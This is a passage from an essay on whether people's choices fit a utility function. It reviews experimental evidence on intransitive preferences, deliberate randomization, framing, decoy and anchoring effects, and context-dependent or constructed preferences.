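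The same formula can describe two situations. Maria might misjudge how long teachers work, in which case she has one utility function and makes errors. Or she might care more about money in the week when the rent is due, in which case her utilities have changed. The claim that her choices approximately fit one utility function holds only if the variation in them is error.

### Tversky's gambles

The classic evidence for cycles comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, who designed five gambles to produce them:

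| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize in dollars but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so the same people might choose e over a.

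Eighteen Harvard students did a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. By the logit rule, this student should have picked a over e more than 99% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students' majority choices formed cycles, always in the direction Tversky had predicted.

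Another student described the rule almost exactly: take the higher payoff when the gambles are close, and the higher probability when they are far apart. Asked whether this could lead to cycles, the student didn't think so but wasn't sure.

Tversky thought that people use such rules outside the laboratory too. His example is a buyer who starts with the simplest version of a car at $2,089. The buyer adds power steering because it seems worth the small extra cost, then a radio and power brakes for the same reason, until the price reaches $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the simplest car to the one with all the additions, even though each addition seemed worthwhile.

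A second experiment was closer to a choice among plans. Students compared college applicants on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. For the 15 students Tversky kept after a preliminary session, 31% of the sets of three applicants produced majority cycles, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy but transitive choosers. However, he had told the students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to telling them to ignore small differences in ability.

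Tversky doubted that the behaviour was irrational. The rule of ignoring small differences saves effort and usually approximates what a person wants well, and he had designed the gambles to exploit the cases where it doesn't. This fits the corrected reading if there was a "true preference" for the rule to approximate, an assumption the experiments rely on but don't test.

### Mixtures of rankings

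Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that majority cycles don't prove that a person's preferences are circular. She may have a transitive ranking every time she chooses, but not always the same one.

Call teaching A, management B and the café C. Suppose Maria picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and C over A 55% of the time. Her majority choices go round in a circle, but she could have produced these rates with four ordinary rankings:

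| Ranking, best to worst | How often she has it | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | 15% | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | 25% | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 60% | 60% | 55% |

There is a simple test for whether such a mixture exists. No transitive ranking can have "yes" in all three columns, because that would be a cycle. Each ranking therefore contributes at most two, and the average over any mixture is at most two as well:

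P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the *triangle inequality*. Maria's rates satisfy it, since they add up to 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.75. If all three rates were 0.70, they would add up to 2.10, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. With up to five options, if the rates satisfy the inequality for every set of three options, in both directions around the cycle, some mixture of transitive rankings can produce them.

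Tversky's student with the 15% figure fails the test slightly. The student's rates for choosing a over d (45%), d over e (85%) and e over a (85%) add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2. But each rate comes from only 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily explain this student's failures. Six of Tversky's eight students had rates that failed the test somewhere, but only one failed by a statistically significant amount.

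Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without preselecting them. They used updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets, one with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Of the 54 sets of choices, 23 passed the test perfectly and only two failed significantly, both from the same student. The test can detect violations, since it rejected about 77% of simulated choosers whose true rates broke the inequality.

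This defends transitivity well but the approximate reading poorly. In the table, Maria ranks her plans A, B, C on some occasions and in the reverse order on others. She has a ranking whenever she chooses, but one utility function with logit errors can't produce a majority cycle of this kind. If her rankings really vary like this, the local reading describes her better.

The triangle inequality can also give the wrong result. Suppose someone always prefers x to y and y to z, but chooses against this ranking by mistake 5% of the time on each of those pairs and 25% of the time between x and z. The rates at which she chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15. This exceeds the limit of 2, so she fails the test even though she has a single transitive ranking. Conversely, someone who has a circular preference half the time and the opposite circular preference the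 other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. Her rates would add up to 1.5, so she would pass without ever having a transitive ranking.

### Cycles that are hard to blame on noise

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles in a different kind of gamble. In the set that produced the most, each gamble had three equally likely prizes:

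- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

The design came from a mathematical puzzle. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who always picked the more likely winner in each pair would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

One hundred students at Warwick chose between each pair twice, with other tasks in between. The first time, 59 of them cycled on this set, all in the opposite direction to the one the likely-winner rule predicts. They chose the certain £10 over X, Z over the certain £10, and X over Z.

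That is more than noise would usually produce. Under the logit rule, even people who were indifferent among all three gambles would cycle only 25% of the time. If people drew a new transitive ranking for every question, the triangle inequality would limit the rate of cycles in one direction to (2/3)³, or about 30%. The students who changed their answers least between the two rounds had more cycles than the others, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the cycles were mostly slips.

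Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three gambles. In the set above, Y came first 48.5% of the time, although students picked Y over Z only 35.5% of the time when those were the only options. A fixed mixture of rankings can't produce both results, because every ranking that puts Y first also puts Y above Z. But the students may have valued the gambles differently when they saw all three, which would be a context effect and not necessarily a cycle.

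Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argued that neither majority choices nor the triangle inequality can settle the matter, and used the repeated answers to estimate error directly. Suppose a person has a fixed preference and gives the wrong answer with probability e. She gives different answers on two occasions with probability

2e(1 − e)

so if 18% of people switch, the error rate is about 10%. This works whether or not her preferences are transitive.

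In the set above, 26 students gave the same cycle both times. At Birnbaum's estimated error rates (26%, 10% and 12% for the three questions), a person with a transitive ranking would do that at most about 4% of the time. He estimated that 51% of the students had a truly circular preference in this set, and 34% and 38% in two others. His model fitted the first set badly, partly because many students abandoned the cycle the second time, but it fitted the other two well. The evidence in the remaining eight sets was weaker. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, took the reanalysis as general support for the original finding.

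How often these cycles appear depends heavily on the gambles. Butler and Pogrebna included one set of a more familiar type, with a long shot, a likely smaller prize and a sure thing, and only 6% of answers to it were cyclic. The experiment shows that many people have circular preferences among some gambles, but we can't infer from it how often they have them in ordinary choices.

#### Using response times

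In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) separate preference from noise by looking at how long people take to choose. People generally choose more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value. A cycle caused by error should therefore include some slow choices.

The test compares how often a participant chose each option within every possible time limit. Suppose she picks x over y 12 times out of 20. If x is also at least as common as y among her answers within one second, within two seconds and so on, the test implies that she prefers x. If y is more common among her fastest answers, the test is inconclusive, even though she picked x more often overall.

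Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this test to two earlier experiments with 60 and 30 people. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same person chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences passed the test. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, so ignoring small differences in probability can't explain it. Ignoring small differences in the prize could.

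Among loops of options where the test could settle every preference, an average of 19% were circular in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The test left about four fifths of the ordinary majority cycles unsettled in the first experiment and three fifths in the second, so noise may explain those.

The method also deals with changing tastes. If Maria's utilities vary, the test finds which plan has the higher *average* utility, and average utilities can't form a cycle. This is an advance on the triangle inequality, but it assumes that her speed reflects how far apart the options are. If Maria used one rule when she was in a hurry and another when she wasn't, her fast answers wouldn't necessarily reflect her strongest preferences. Also, 20 answers per pair, as in the second experiment, are too few to measure her choice rates and response times exactly, so luck could account for some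 of the cycles, though I would be surprised if it accounted for all of them.

### Choosing differently on purpose

The explanations so far assume that a person who gives different answers to the same question has either made a mistake or changed her mind. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their answers deliberately. They repeated some questions far apart, as most experiments do. They asked others three times in a row, after telling participants that the question would be the same.

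*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% of participants gave different answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Their tastes are unlikely to have changed between consecutive repetitions, and they didn't need to remember an answer from half an hour earlier. Participants who varied their answers in this way also tended to do so when the repetitions were far apart, so some of what looks like noise in ordinary experiments may be deliberate.

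In a replication, *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found the same persistent variation and reported that neither task difficulty nor mental load explained it. People varied their answers more systematically when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted.

People may vary their answers to a repeated question on purpose, which is a problem for the approximate reading because it treats the less common answer as a slip. Suppose Maria picks lottery A in seven repetitions out of ten and lottery B in three. The logit rule with β = 1 implies that A's utility is higher by about 0.85. But if the experimenter will pay out one of her ten answers at random, she has given herself a 70% chance of playing A and a 30% chance of playing B. If she wanted that mixture, none of her answers was a mistake, and 0.85 doesn't measure the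 difference in utility between A and B.

Expected utility can't explain why she would want the mixture. If A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 8, a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so she would do better to pick A every time. The mixture is as good as her best option only if she is indifferent between A and B. If she strictly prefers the mixture to both, she violates independence, although she may still have a stable ranking of whole mixtures. A utility function would then fit her choices in the basic sense, but a tester who scores each answer separately would miss that fit.

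Not everyone who mixes has such a preference. In Agranov, Healy and Nielsen's *Stable Randomization*, people answered the same question twenty times at once, and a sizeable fraction mixed their answers even when one option gave better chances of more money. It is hard to see what they gained by mixing, and some responded when the experimenters intervened. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations and found that ordinary random variation in choice accounted for most mixing, and a taste for mixtures for little. A tester therefore can't assume that variation is all deliberate or all error.

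Some evidence also comes from larger decisions. *Deliberately Stochastic* describes work by Dwenger and colleagues, who found patterns resembling deliberate randomisation in applications to German universities, where students have to submit several rankings. An applicant who can't decide between two courses might prefer to leave the choice to the procedure.

### Error, changing tastes or a real cycle?

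A tester who wants to know why Maria's answers conflict should ask about all three pairs in one sitting, then repeat the sitting on other days. Separate rates for each pair aren't enough, because different causes can produce the same rates, such as the earlier 60%, 60% and 55%. If Maria's ranking changes only overnight, she will never cycle within a sitting. If it changes at random between questions, she will cycle in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 27% of sittings. If she has a circular preference, she could cycle in most of them. The three rates add up to 1.75 in every case, so the triangle inequality can't distinguish these causes.

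If her choices rarely form cycles within a sitting but her ranking differs from day to day, the tester should suspect changing tastes and look for something that changes with them, such as her mood or bank balance. A utility function that includes that feature might fit all her answers, but the tester should check it on new answers, because if the tester tries enough features, one will fit by chance.

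Error is the better explanation if the choices that don't fit a single ranking are mostly slow, occur mainly on close calls, and become rarer when more is at stake. The tester should also ask the person a few questions twice in a row and tell her they are repeats. If she still varies her answers, the tester can add a small bonus to one option to find out whether she is indifferent. An indifferent person should take the bonus every time, but someone who wants a mixture of the options may sometimes turn it down.

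The evidence for a real cycle is strongest when the tester has predicted its direction from a decision rule, as Tversky did, and Maria then repeats the cycle within sittings more often than her error rate would explain. Such a cycle refutes both the local and the approximate readings, at least for that set of options. It may still fit the corrected reading if the rule makes her overlook something she cares about.

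All this is much easier with gambles than with careers. If a tester asks Maria twenty times whether she would rather teach or manage, she will remember what she said and may repeat it just to seem consistent. The tester could instead vary the salaries and hours slightly and mix in other jobs, as Tversky mixed in other gambles. But then no two questions are quite the same, and the tester has to assume that small changes in a job make only small changes in how much she wants it.

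## Choices that change with context

Psychologists have found that they can shift most people's answers in the same direction by rewording a question, adding an option that hardly anyone wants, or mentioning an irrelevant number. Random error wouldn't produce such a shift. But a person with a stable utility function should respond to new information, so we have to check whether the change of context gave people any.

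### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. Two groups chose between a sure program and a gamble:

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
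| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

The two sure programs are the same, since 200 people live and 400 die in both. The two gambles are also the same. A utility function over the number of survivors can favour the sure program or the gamble, depending on its shape, but it can't favour one in the first row and the other in the second.

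Each student saw only one wording, so none of them contradicted themselves. But 72% chose the sure program under one wording and only 22% did under the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50% of students would have contradicted themselves if shown both wordings, choosing the sure program under the first and the gamble under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with *prospect theory*. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they multiply each value by a decision weight π that differs somewhat from the probability. The value of an option that gives x with probability p and y with probability q is usually

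π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

In a version from 1992, the two psychologists estimated that for a typical person

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

If the question is about saving lives, the reference point is that all 600 people die. Leaving decision weights aside, saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93, so the sure program has the higher value. If the question is about deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies. Then 400 certain deaths are worth about −438, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −418, so the gamble has the higher value. The factor of 2.25 makes losses weigh more than equal gains, but it multiplies both options in the second problem, so it doesn't change which one is better. The reversal comes from the exponent below 1, which makes each further life count for less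 than the one before.

The framing effect has replicated well. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, estimates its size at about 0.6 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people making a given choice. A joint replication by dozens of laboratories and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries both found effects of about this size. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on one platform chose the sure program when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0% did when they were described as deaths. People who had seen the problem before responded much as the others did.

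In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, most people made a clear mistake. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both. The first was between a sure $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The second was between losing $750 for sure and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

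The corrected reading easily accounts for this second result, because nobody wants the worse combination once they see that it is worse. The disease problem is harder to account for, because someone who notices that the two wordings describe the same programs learns that she should give the same answer to both, but not which answer to give.

### What the wording tells people

The two wordings may not mean the same thing to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Similarly, a reader might take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The sure program would then look better than the gamble in the first problem and worse in the second, and one utility function could produce both choices.

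DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much of the framing effect comes from these gaps in the descriptions. He gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wordings, people gambled 23.8% of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 47.5% when they were described as losses. Other participants, who read complete descriptions such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", gambled 25.0% of the time with gains and 34.9% with losses. The incomplete descriptions seem to account for more than half of the standard effect, but a difference of about 10 points remains. Earlier, much smaller studies had usually found no difference with complete descriptions.

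DeKay even reversed the effect by choosing which half of each option to mention. When the gains version included only the 400 people the sure program would not save and the gamble's chance of saving all 600, people gambled 62.0% of the time. When the losses version included only the 200 who would not die and the gamble's chance that all 600 would die, they gambled 20.7% of the time. This is hard for prospect theory to explain, because it doesn't specify how people treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved".

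It is less clear that people took the numbers to mean "at least" that many. An earlier study found that people do this more often with the sure option than with the gamble. If this reading explained their choices, the sure option's description should matter more, but in DeKay's data the gamble's description mattered nearly twice as much. His best model instead assumes that people respond to how good or bad each description sounds, which is harder to defend as a response to information.

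The wording of even a complete description can convey information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. A doctor is more likely to mention a treatment's death rate, rather than its survival rate, if the treatment kills more patients than the alternatives do. The psychologists Lim Leong, Craig McKenzie, Shlomi Sher and Johannes Müller-Trede tested this idea with basketball. Some people read how many of his shots a player had made, and others read how many he had missed. Those who read about shots made gave lower guesses for how many shots the average player made. The experimenters then gave these guesses to new participants as background facts, with a neutral description of the player. The new participants rated him more highly if their facts came from someone who had read about shots made. The inference about other players was enough to reproduce the framing effect.

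Someone who changes her rating for this reason has different beliefs but the same preferences. The 10-point difference that remains in DeKay's experiment might have a similar cause, if people take the word "saved" as a sign that the writer favours the sure program. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that a coin toss decided the wording. If the difference disappeared, it probably came from an inference about the writer.

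### Frames as reasons

A frame can also draw a person's attention to a reason they would otherwise have neglected. In *Rational framing effects*, Bermúdez (2022) thinks that the disease problem is a simple case of words priming a response, but he argues that other framing effects are rational, even when the person knows that both descriptions apply to the same act. For example, Macbeth prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, and prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, although he knows that taking the throne *is* murdering the king. Each description brings out a consideration that he cares about.

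Maria could be in a milder version of this position. She would rather stay on the ward than abandon her patients, and she would rather train the next generation than stay on the ward. She knows that enrolling on the teaching course would mean both abandoning her patients and training the next generation.

*Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) objects that people in Bermúdez's examples know that the two descriptions pick out the same outcome, so it is hard to see how their preferences could apply to that outcome only under a particular description. This seems right about the decision itself. Maria will either enrol or not, however the choice is described, so at some point she has to weigh the patients against the pupils.

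But Maria may not yet have a view about how the two considerations compare. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, point out that the rule that descriptions shouldn't affect choices presupposes complete preferences. If she hasn't ranked the considerations, a description that settles the matter one way hasn't distorted anything. This is a good defence of her rationality, but it fits the local reading and abandons the claim that she had one utility function all along.

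### Adding a worse flat

Suppose Maria takes the teaching course and needs somewhere to live. She can't decide between flat A, which costs $1,200 a month and is 10 minutes from the school, and flat B, which costs $900 and is 35 minutes away. The agent then shows her flat D, which costs $950 and is 40 minutes away. D is worse than B in both respects, so she has no reason to take it. But in experiments of this kind, adding an option like D makes people more likely to choose B. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect* and call D a *decoy*.

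Adding random errors to fixed utilities can't produce this effect, as Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, shows in one line. Maria picks B from all three flats only if its utility plus error beats both of the others. She picks it from the first two if it beats A. Therefore

P(B beats A and D) ≤ P(B beats A)

and an extra flat can't raise B's share. This is true however large the errors are, provided that the new flat doesn't alter those for A and B.

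In an early experiment, 93 people chose between pairs of products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two features such as price and quality. Two weeks later they saw the same pairs with a decoy added, a third option that was worse than one of the original two. The share of choices going to the option that was better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points. Douglas Wedell later found the same effect with gambles. One pair was an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. Each participant saw the pair once with a decoy that was worse than the first gamble (a 78% chance of $10) and once with a decoy that was worse than the second (a 62% chance of $13). In about 20% of cases, people switched gambles, each time choosing the one that was better than the decoy.

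#### Why a maximiser might switch

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that people should be influenced by decoys if they are unsure what their options are worth. In their model, a person judges the options by roughly calculating each one's overall value and by comparing them on each feature. Comparing features is easier. Maria may struggle to say how much rent a shorter journey is worth, but she can see that $900 is less than $950.

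A simplified example shows how the second source can help. Suppose each flat is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to Maria. A and B each win on one feature, so she learns nothing from comparing them and expects 50 from both. When D is added, she learns that B is worth more than D. The better of two random flats is worth about 67 on average, so she should now expect about 67 from B. D is cheaper than A but further away, so she still expects 50 from A and should choose B.

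If D were worse than both A and B, she would expect 62.5 from each, and D would not lead her to favour either one. Wedell's data fit this, since the attraction effect disappeared in a symmetric condition where both main gambles were better than the decoy.

In simulations, a chooser who used both sources of evidence earned more than one who relied on calculation alone. Decoys had no effect when the calculation was perfectly accurate, and their effect grew as it became less accurate. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three of the model's parameters to Wedell's data, its predictions were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Some of this accuracy comes from testing the model on the same data used to set its parameters. When they fitted the model only to the switches away from the option that beat the decoy, it still predicted attraction effects in the right conditions, but overestimated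 their size.

On this account, the decoy changes Maria's estimate of her utilities but not the utilities themselves, as a new flat might if she knew little about local rents. Natenzon suggests a similar explanation for túngara frogs, whose choice of mates can reverse when a third male is available. The frogs may have had only limited information about each male, so their reversals may not be irrational, although biologists had called them that.

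The argument does depend on where the decoy comes from. If D is a more or less random flat, it is evidence in B's favour. But if the agent chose D to make B look good, Maria should disregard it, since he could just as easily have found a decoy for A. Experimenters also choose decoys to make one option look good. Participants may be applying a rule that works in ordinary markets, in which case their choices in the laboratory are understandable mistakes.

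#### When decoys stop working

Howes and colleagues list several things that weaken the attraction effect, including fuller descriptions of the features and higher blood sugar. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, found that the decoy has less influence when the two main options differ more in value. We would expect this if decoys matter mainly when a person can't tell which option is better. The effect also tends to shrink under time pressure, so haste doesn't explain it.

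The attraction effect seems to depend heavily on how the options are presented. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared when they described options with numbers, but usually not when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in the same year that most of their attempts to produce it had failed. In 2018 Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found that people who compared the sizes of rectangles became less likely to choose the one that beat the decoy, although an earlier experiment with rectangles had found the usual attraction effect.

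Howes and colleagues' model can explain why pictures weaken the effect. A decoy helps only if people can see that it is worse, which is obvious from a table of rents but not from photographs of two kitchens. In the simulations, more errors in comparing features meant fewer reversals. The reversed effect is harder to explain with this model, because learning that B beats something shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of B.

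Decoys therefore reliably cause problems for the approximate reading only when options differ on a few numerical features and are close in value. Jobs listed by salary and holiday come close to meeting these conditions, but Maria's original three plans don't, because she compared them by imagining what each life would be like.

### Anchors

A number can affect what people are willing to pay for a product even if it obviously has nothing to do with the product. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment with 55 business students and six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Their answers could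 determine a real purchase.

Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* because the students' valuations were orderly relative to one another, but their overall level depended on an arbitrary starting point.

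Testing each session separately with GARP could miss a change in someone's valuations between sessions. Suppose a low number leads Maria to value a keyboard at $20 and a trackball at $10, and a high number leads her to value them at $40 and $20. At a price of $30, she would buy the keyboard after the high number but not after the low one, even though her choices within each session fit a utility function.

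The students' own social security numbers seem to hold no information about what a keyboard was worth to them. A defender of stable utilities can say that the students didn't know its worth, so they started from the number in front of them and adjusted too little. That would be an error, which is consistent with the view that choices fit a utility function once errors are corrected. But correcting the error requires an exact price that the anchor moved the student away from. If any price between $16 and $56 would have seemed reasonable to her, there may be no such price.

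The evidence for large anchoring effects on prices has weakened. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and no effect on how they valued lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect.

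Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research* lists anchoring among the effects that replicated consistently. Participants in that project estimated facts, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. An anchor that shifts a guess about distance shows that people are poor at estimating, but their preferences could still be perfectly stable.

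### Preferences built for the occasion

All these explanations assume that people have a ranking, which the context helps them find or keeps them from finding. In a 1995 paper, the psychologist Paul Slovic set out the opposing view that people construct their preferences, which vary with the context because different situations bring different things to mind.

Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, develop this view for choices among plans. A plan usually serves several goals. Each goal has a value v, and each plan has a weight w for how likely it is to achieve that goal. One simple way to score a plan is

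score of a plan = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

This looks like expected utility with goals in place of outcomes, but context affects which goals are included and how much value each has.

Krantz and Kunreuther's main example is insurance. At the time, $500,000 of flight insurance bought at an airport cost $25 to $50 for one flight. A general policy that paid $500,000 for a fatal accident on any commercial flight, and covered much else, cost about $12 a month. People who buy flight insurance may be paying for peace of mind or to show that they care about their families. Krantz and Kunreuther suspect that far fewer people would buy it in a grocery shop, where those goals are less likely to come to mind.

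Flood insurance shows how the scoring works. In this table the chances come from Krantz and Kunreuther's example, while the values are made up:

| Goal | Value | Chance with insurance | Chance without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid even a small loss | 10 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 200 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Avoid constant worry about floods | v | 1 | 0 |

With insurance, the homeowner has no chance of avoiding a small loss, because the premium is itself a small loss. Buying insurance scores 200 + v, where v is the value of her peace of mind, and going without scores 8.5 + 196 = 204.5, so she buys if v is above 4.5. After she sees a flood on the news, v might be 10, and after several dry years it might be 2. She would then buy in the first case but not the second, even if her estimate of the risk were the same.

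Krantz and Kunreuther accept that a utility function with several attributes could represent the choices at least approximately if the values of the goals were stable. Their disagreement with utility theory is therefore partly about measurable facts. Researchers could ask homeowners how much they worry about floods, and how likely they think a flood is, before and after a flood elsewhere. If only the estimate of the risk changed, a stable utility function could still represent their choices. If the worry itself changed, one could still treat "insured and calm" as a different outcome in wet and dry years, but the function would then need to include news of floods.

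The examples in their paper do more to show that the account is plausible than that it is correct. They don't commit to one formula for combining goals, and their evidence that people use several formulas is only anecdotal. The theory does explain why the same person might defend two conflicting choices. Each seemed best given the goals she had in mind when she made it. Whether she would still defend both after comparing them is a separate question.

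### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv go further in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* and doubt that the brain normally assigns values to options. By "value" they mean a single number for what something is worth, on a scale that covers everything from food to free time. They accept that people can work out such numbers with effort, but don't think people usually choose this way.

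Someone looking for a flat can choose without calculating an overall value for each one, even though flats differ in rent, size, location and much else. She could pick the feature that matters most and take the flat that is best on it, or take the one that is best on the most features. In laboratory studies that let people choose what to look at, people tend to compare all the options on one feature and then move to the next feature. If they were calculating a total for each option, it would be more natural to read everything about one option first.

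The second of these rules can easily produce a cycle. Suppose Maria ranks three flats like this:

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Journey | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Suppose a person compares three flats two at a time and picks the one that is better on at least two of rent, size and journey. If A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and journey, and C beats A on journey and size, the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits those three choices.

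The usual evidence for values in the brain comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes where some neurons fire more when an animal expects something it prefers. Hayden and Niv point out that in an early study, the neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. If they recorded the reward's worth, they should have fired equally in both cases. Some later studies found more stable responses. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge no one had run. The experimenter would offer two small amounts of juice together and see whether the neurons respond as they do to a single amount twice the size.

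They propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up always taking the third action, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four. It behaves perfectly, but no one could tell from those strengths that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

Such a learner should make mistakes when choosing between options from different settings. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported this kind of mistake in 2015. People learned which of two options more often gave a reward, and separately which of two others less often gave a punishment. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair.

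This is hard to reconcile with people having stored an accurate value for each option. However, they had learned by trial and error, so the result may be better evidence about learned responses than about how people compare imagined plans. Hayden and Niv note that some theories in which the brain computes values, but adjusts them to the range on offer, can explain decoy effects too.

Like Kim's point about the donkey, their argument is weaker against a utility function that only describes choices. But if the brain computed one value for everything, we would have reason to expect consistency across decisions. Without such a computation, any consistency needs another explanation, such as habit, a few strong goals, or one option being better on every feature.

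### Making context part of the utility function

Someone who wants to keep the utility function can let it depend on the context. The utility of flat x, u(x), becomes u(x, c), where c includes the wording, the other flats and anything else that affected the choice. But this can make the function useless for the same reason that trivial utility functions are. Hayden and Niv warn that if any choice can be explained by a value that depends on recent events, the value adds nothing to a list of those events and choices.

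Maria could be offered any of three pairs of flats, or all three flats together, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. An ordinary utility function without ties allows only 6 of them, one for each ranking of the flats. If a flat's utility can differ from set to set, as in u(x, c), all 24 are possible. An observer who assumes an ordinary function can use her choices from the three pairs to predict her choice from the full set, unless those choices already show that no such function fits. Under u(x, c), her choices from the pairs give the observer no basis for predicting her choice from the full set.

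Including context in a utility function can help predict choices when a rule limits how context affects utility. Suppose a flat gets k extra units of utility for every available flat that is worse on all features. This rule adds only one number, k, to Maria's ordinary utilities. An observer could estimate k from a few choices with decoys near B, then predict how much a decoy near A would help A. The rule also implies that a flat worse than both would not affect her choice between them, since both would gain k. If the same rule worked for jobs, with the same k once the units were comparable, that would be good evidence of something stable in how Maria chooses.

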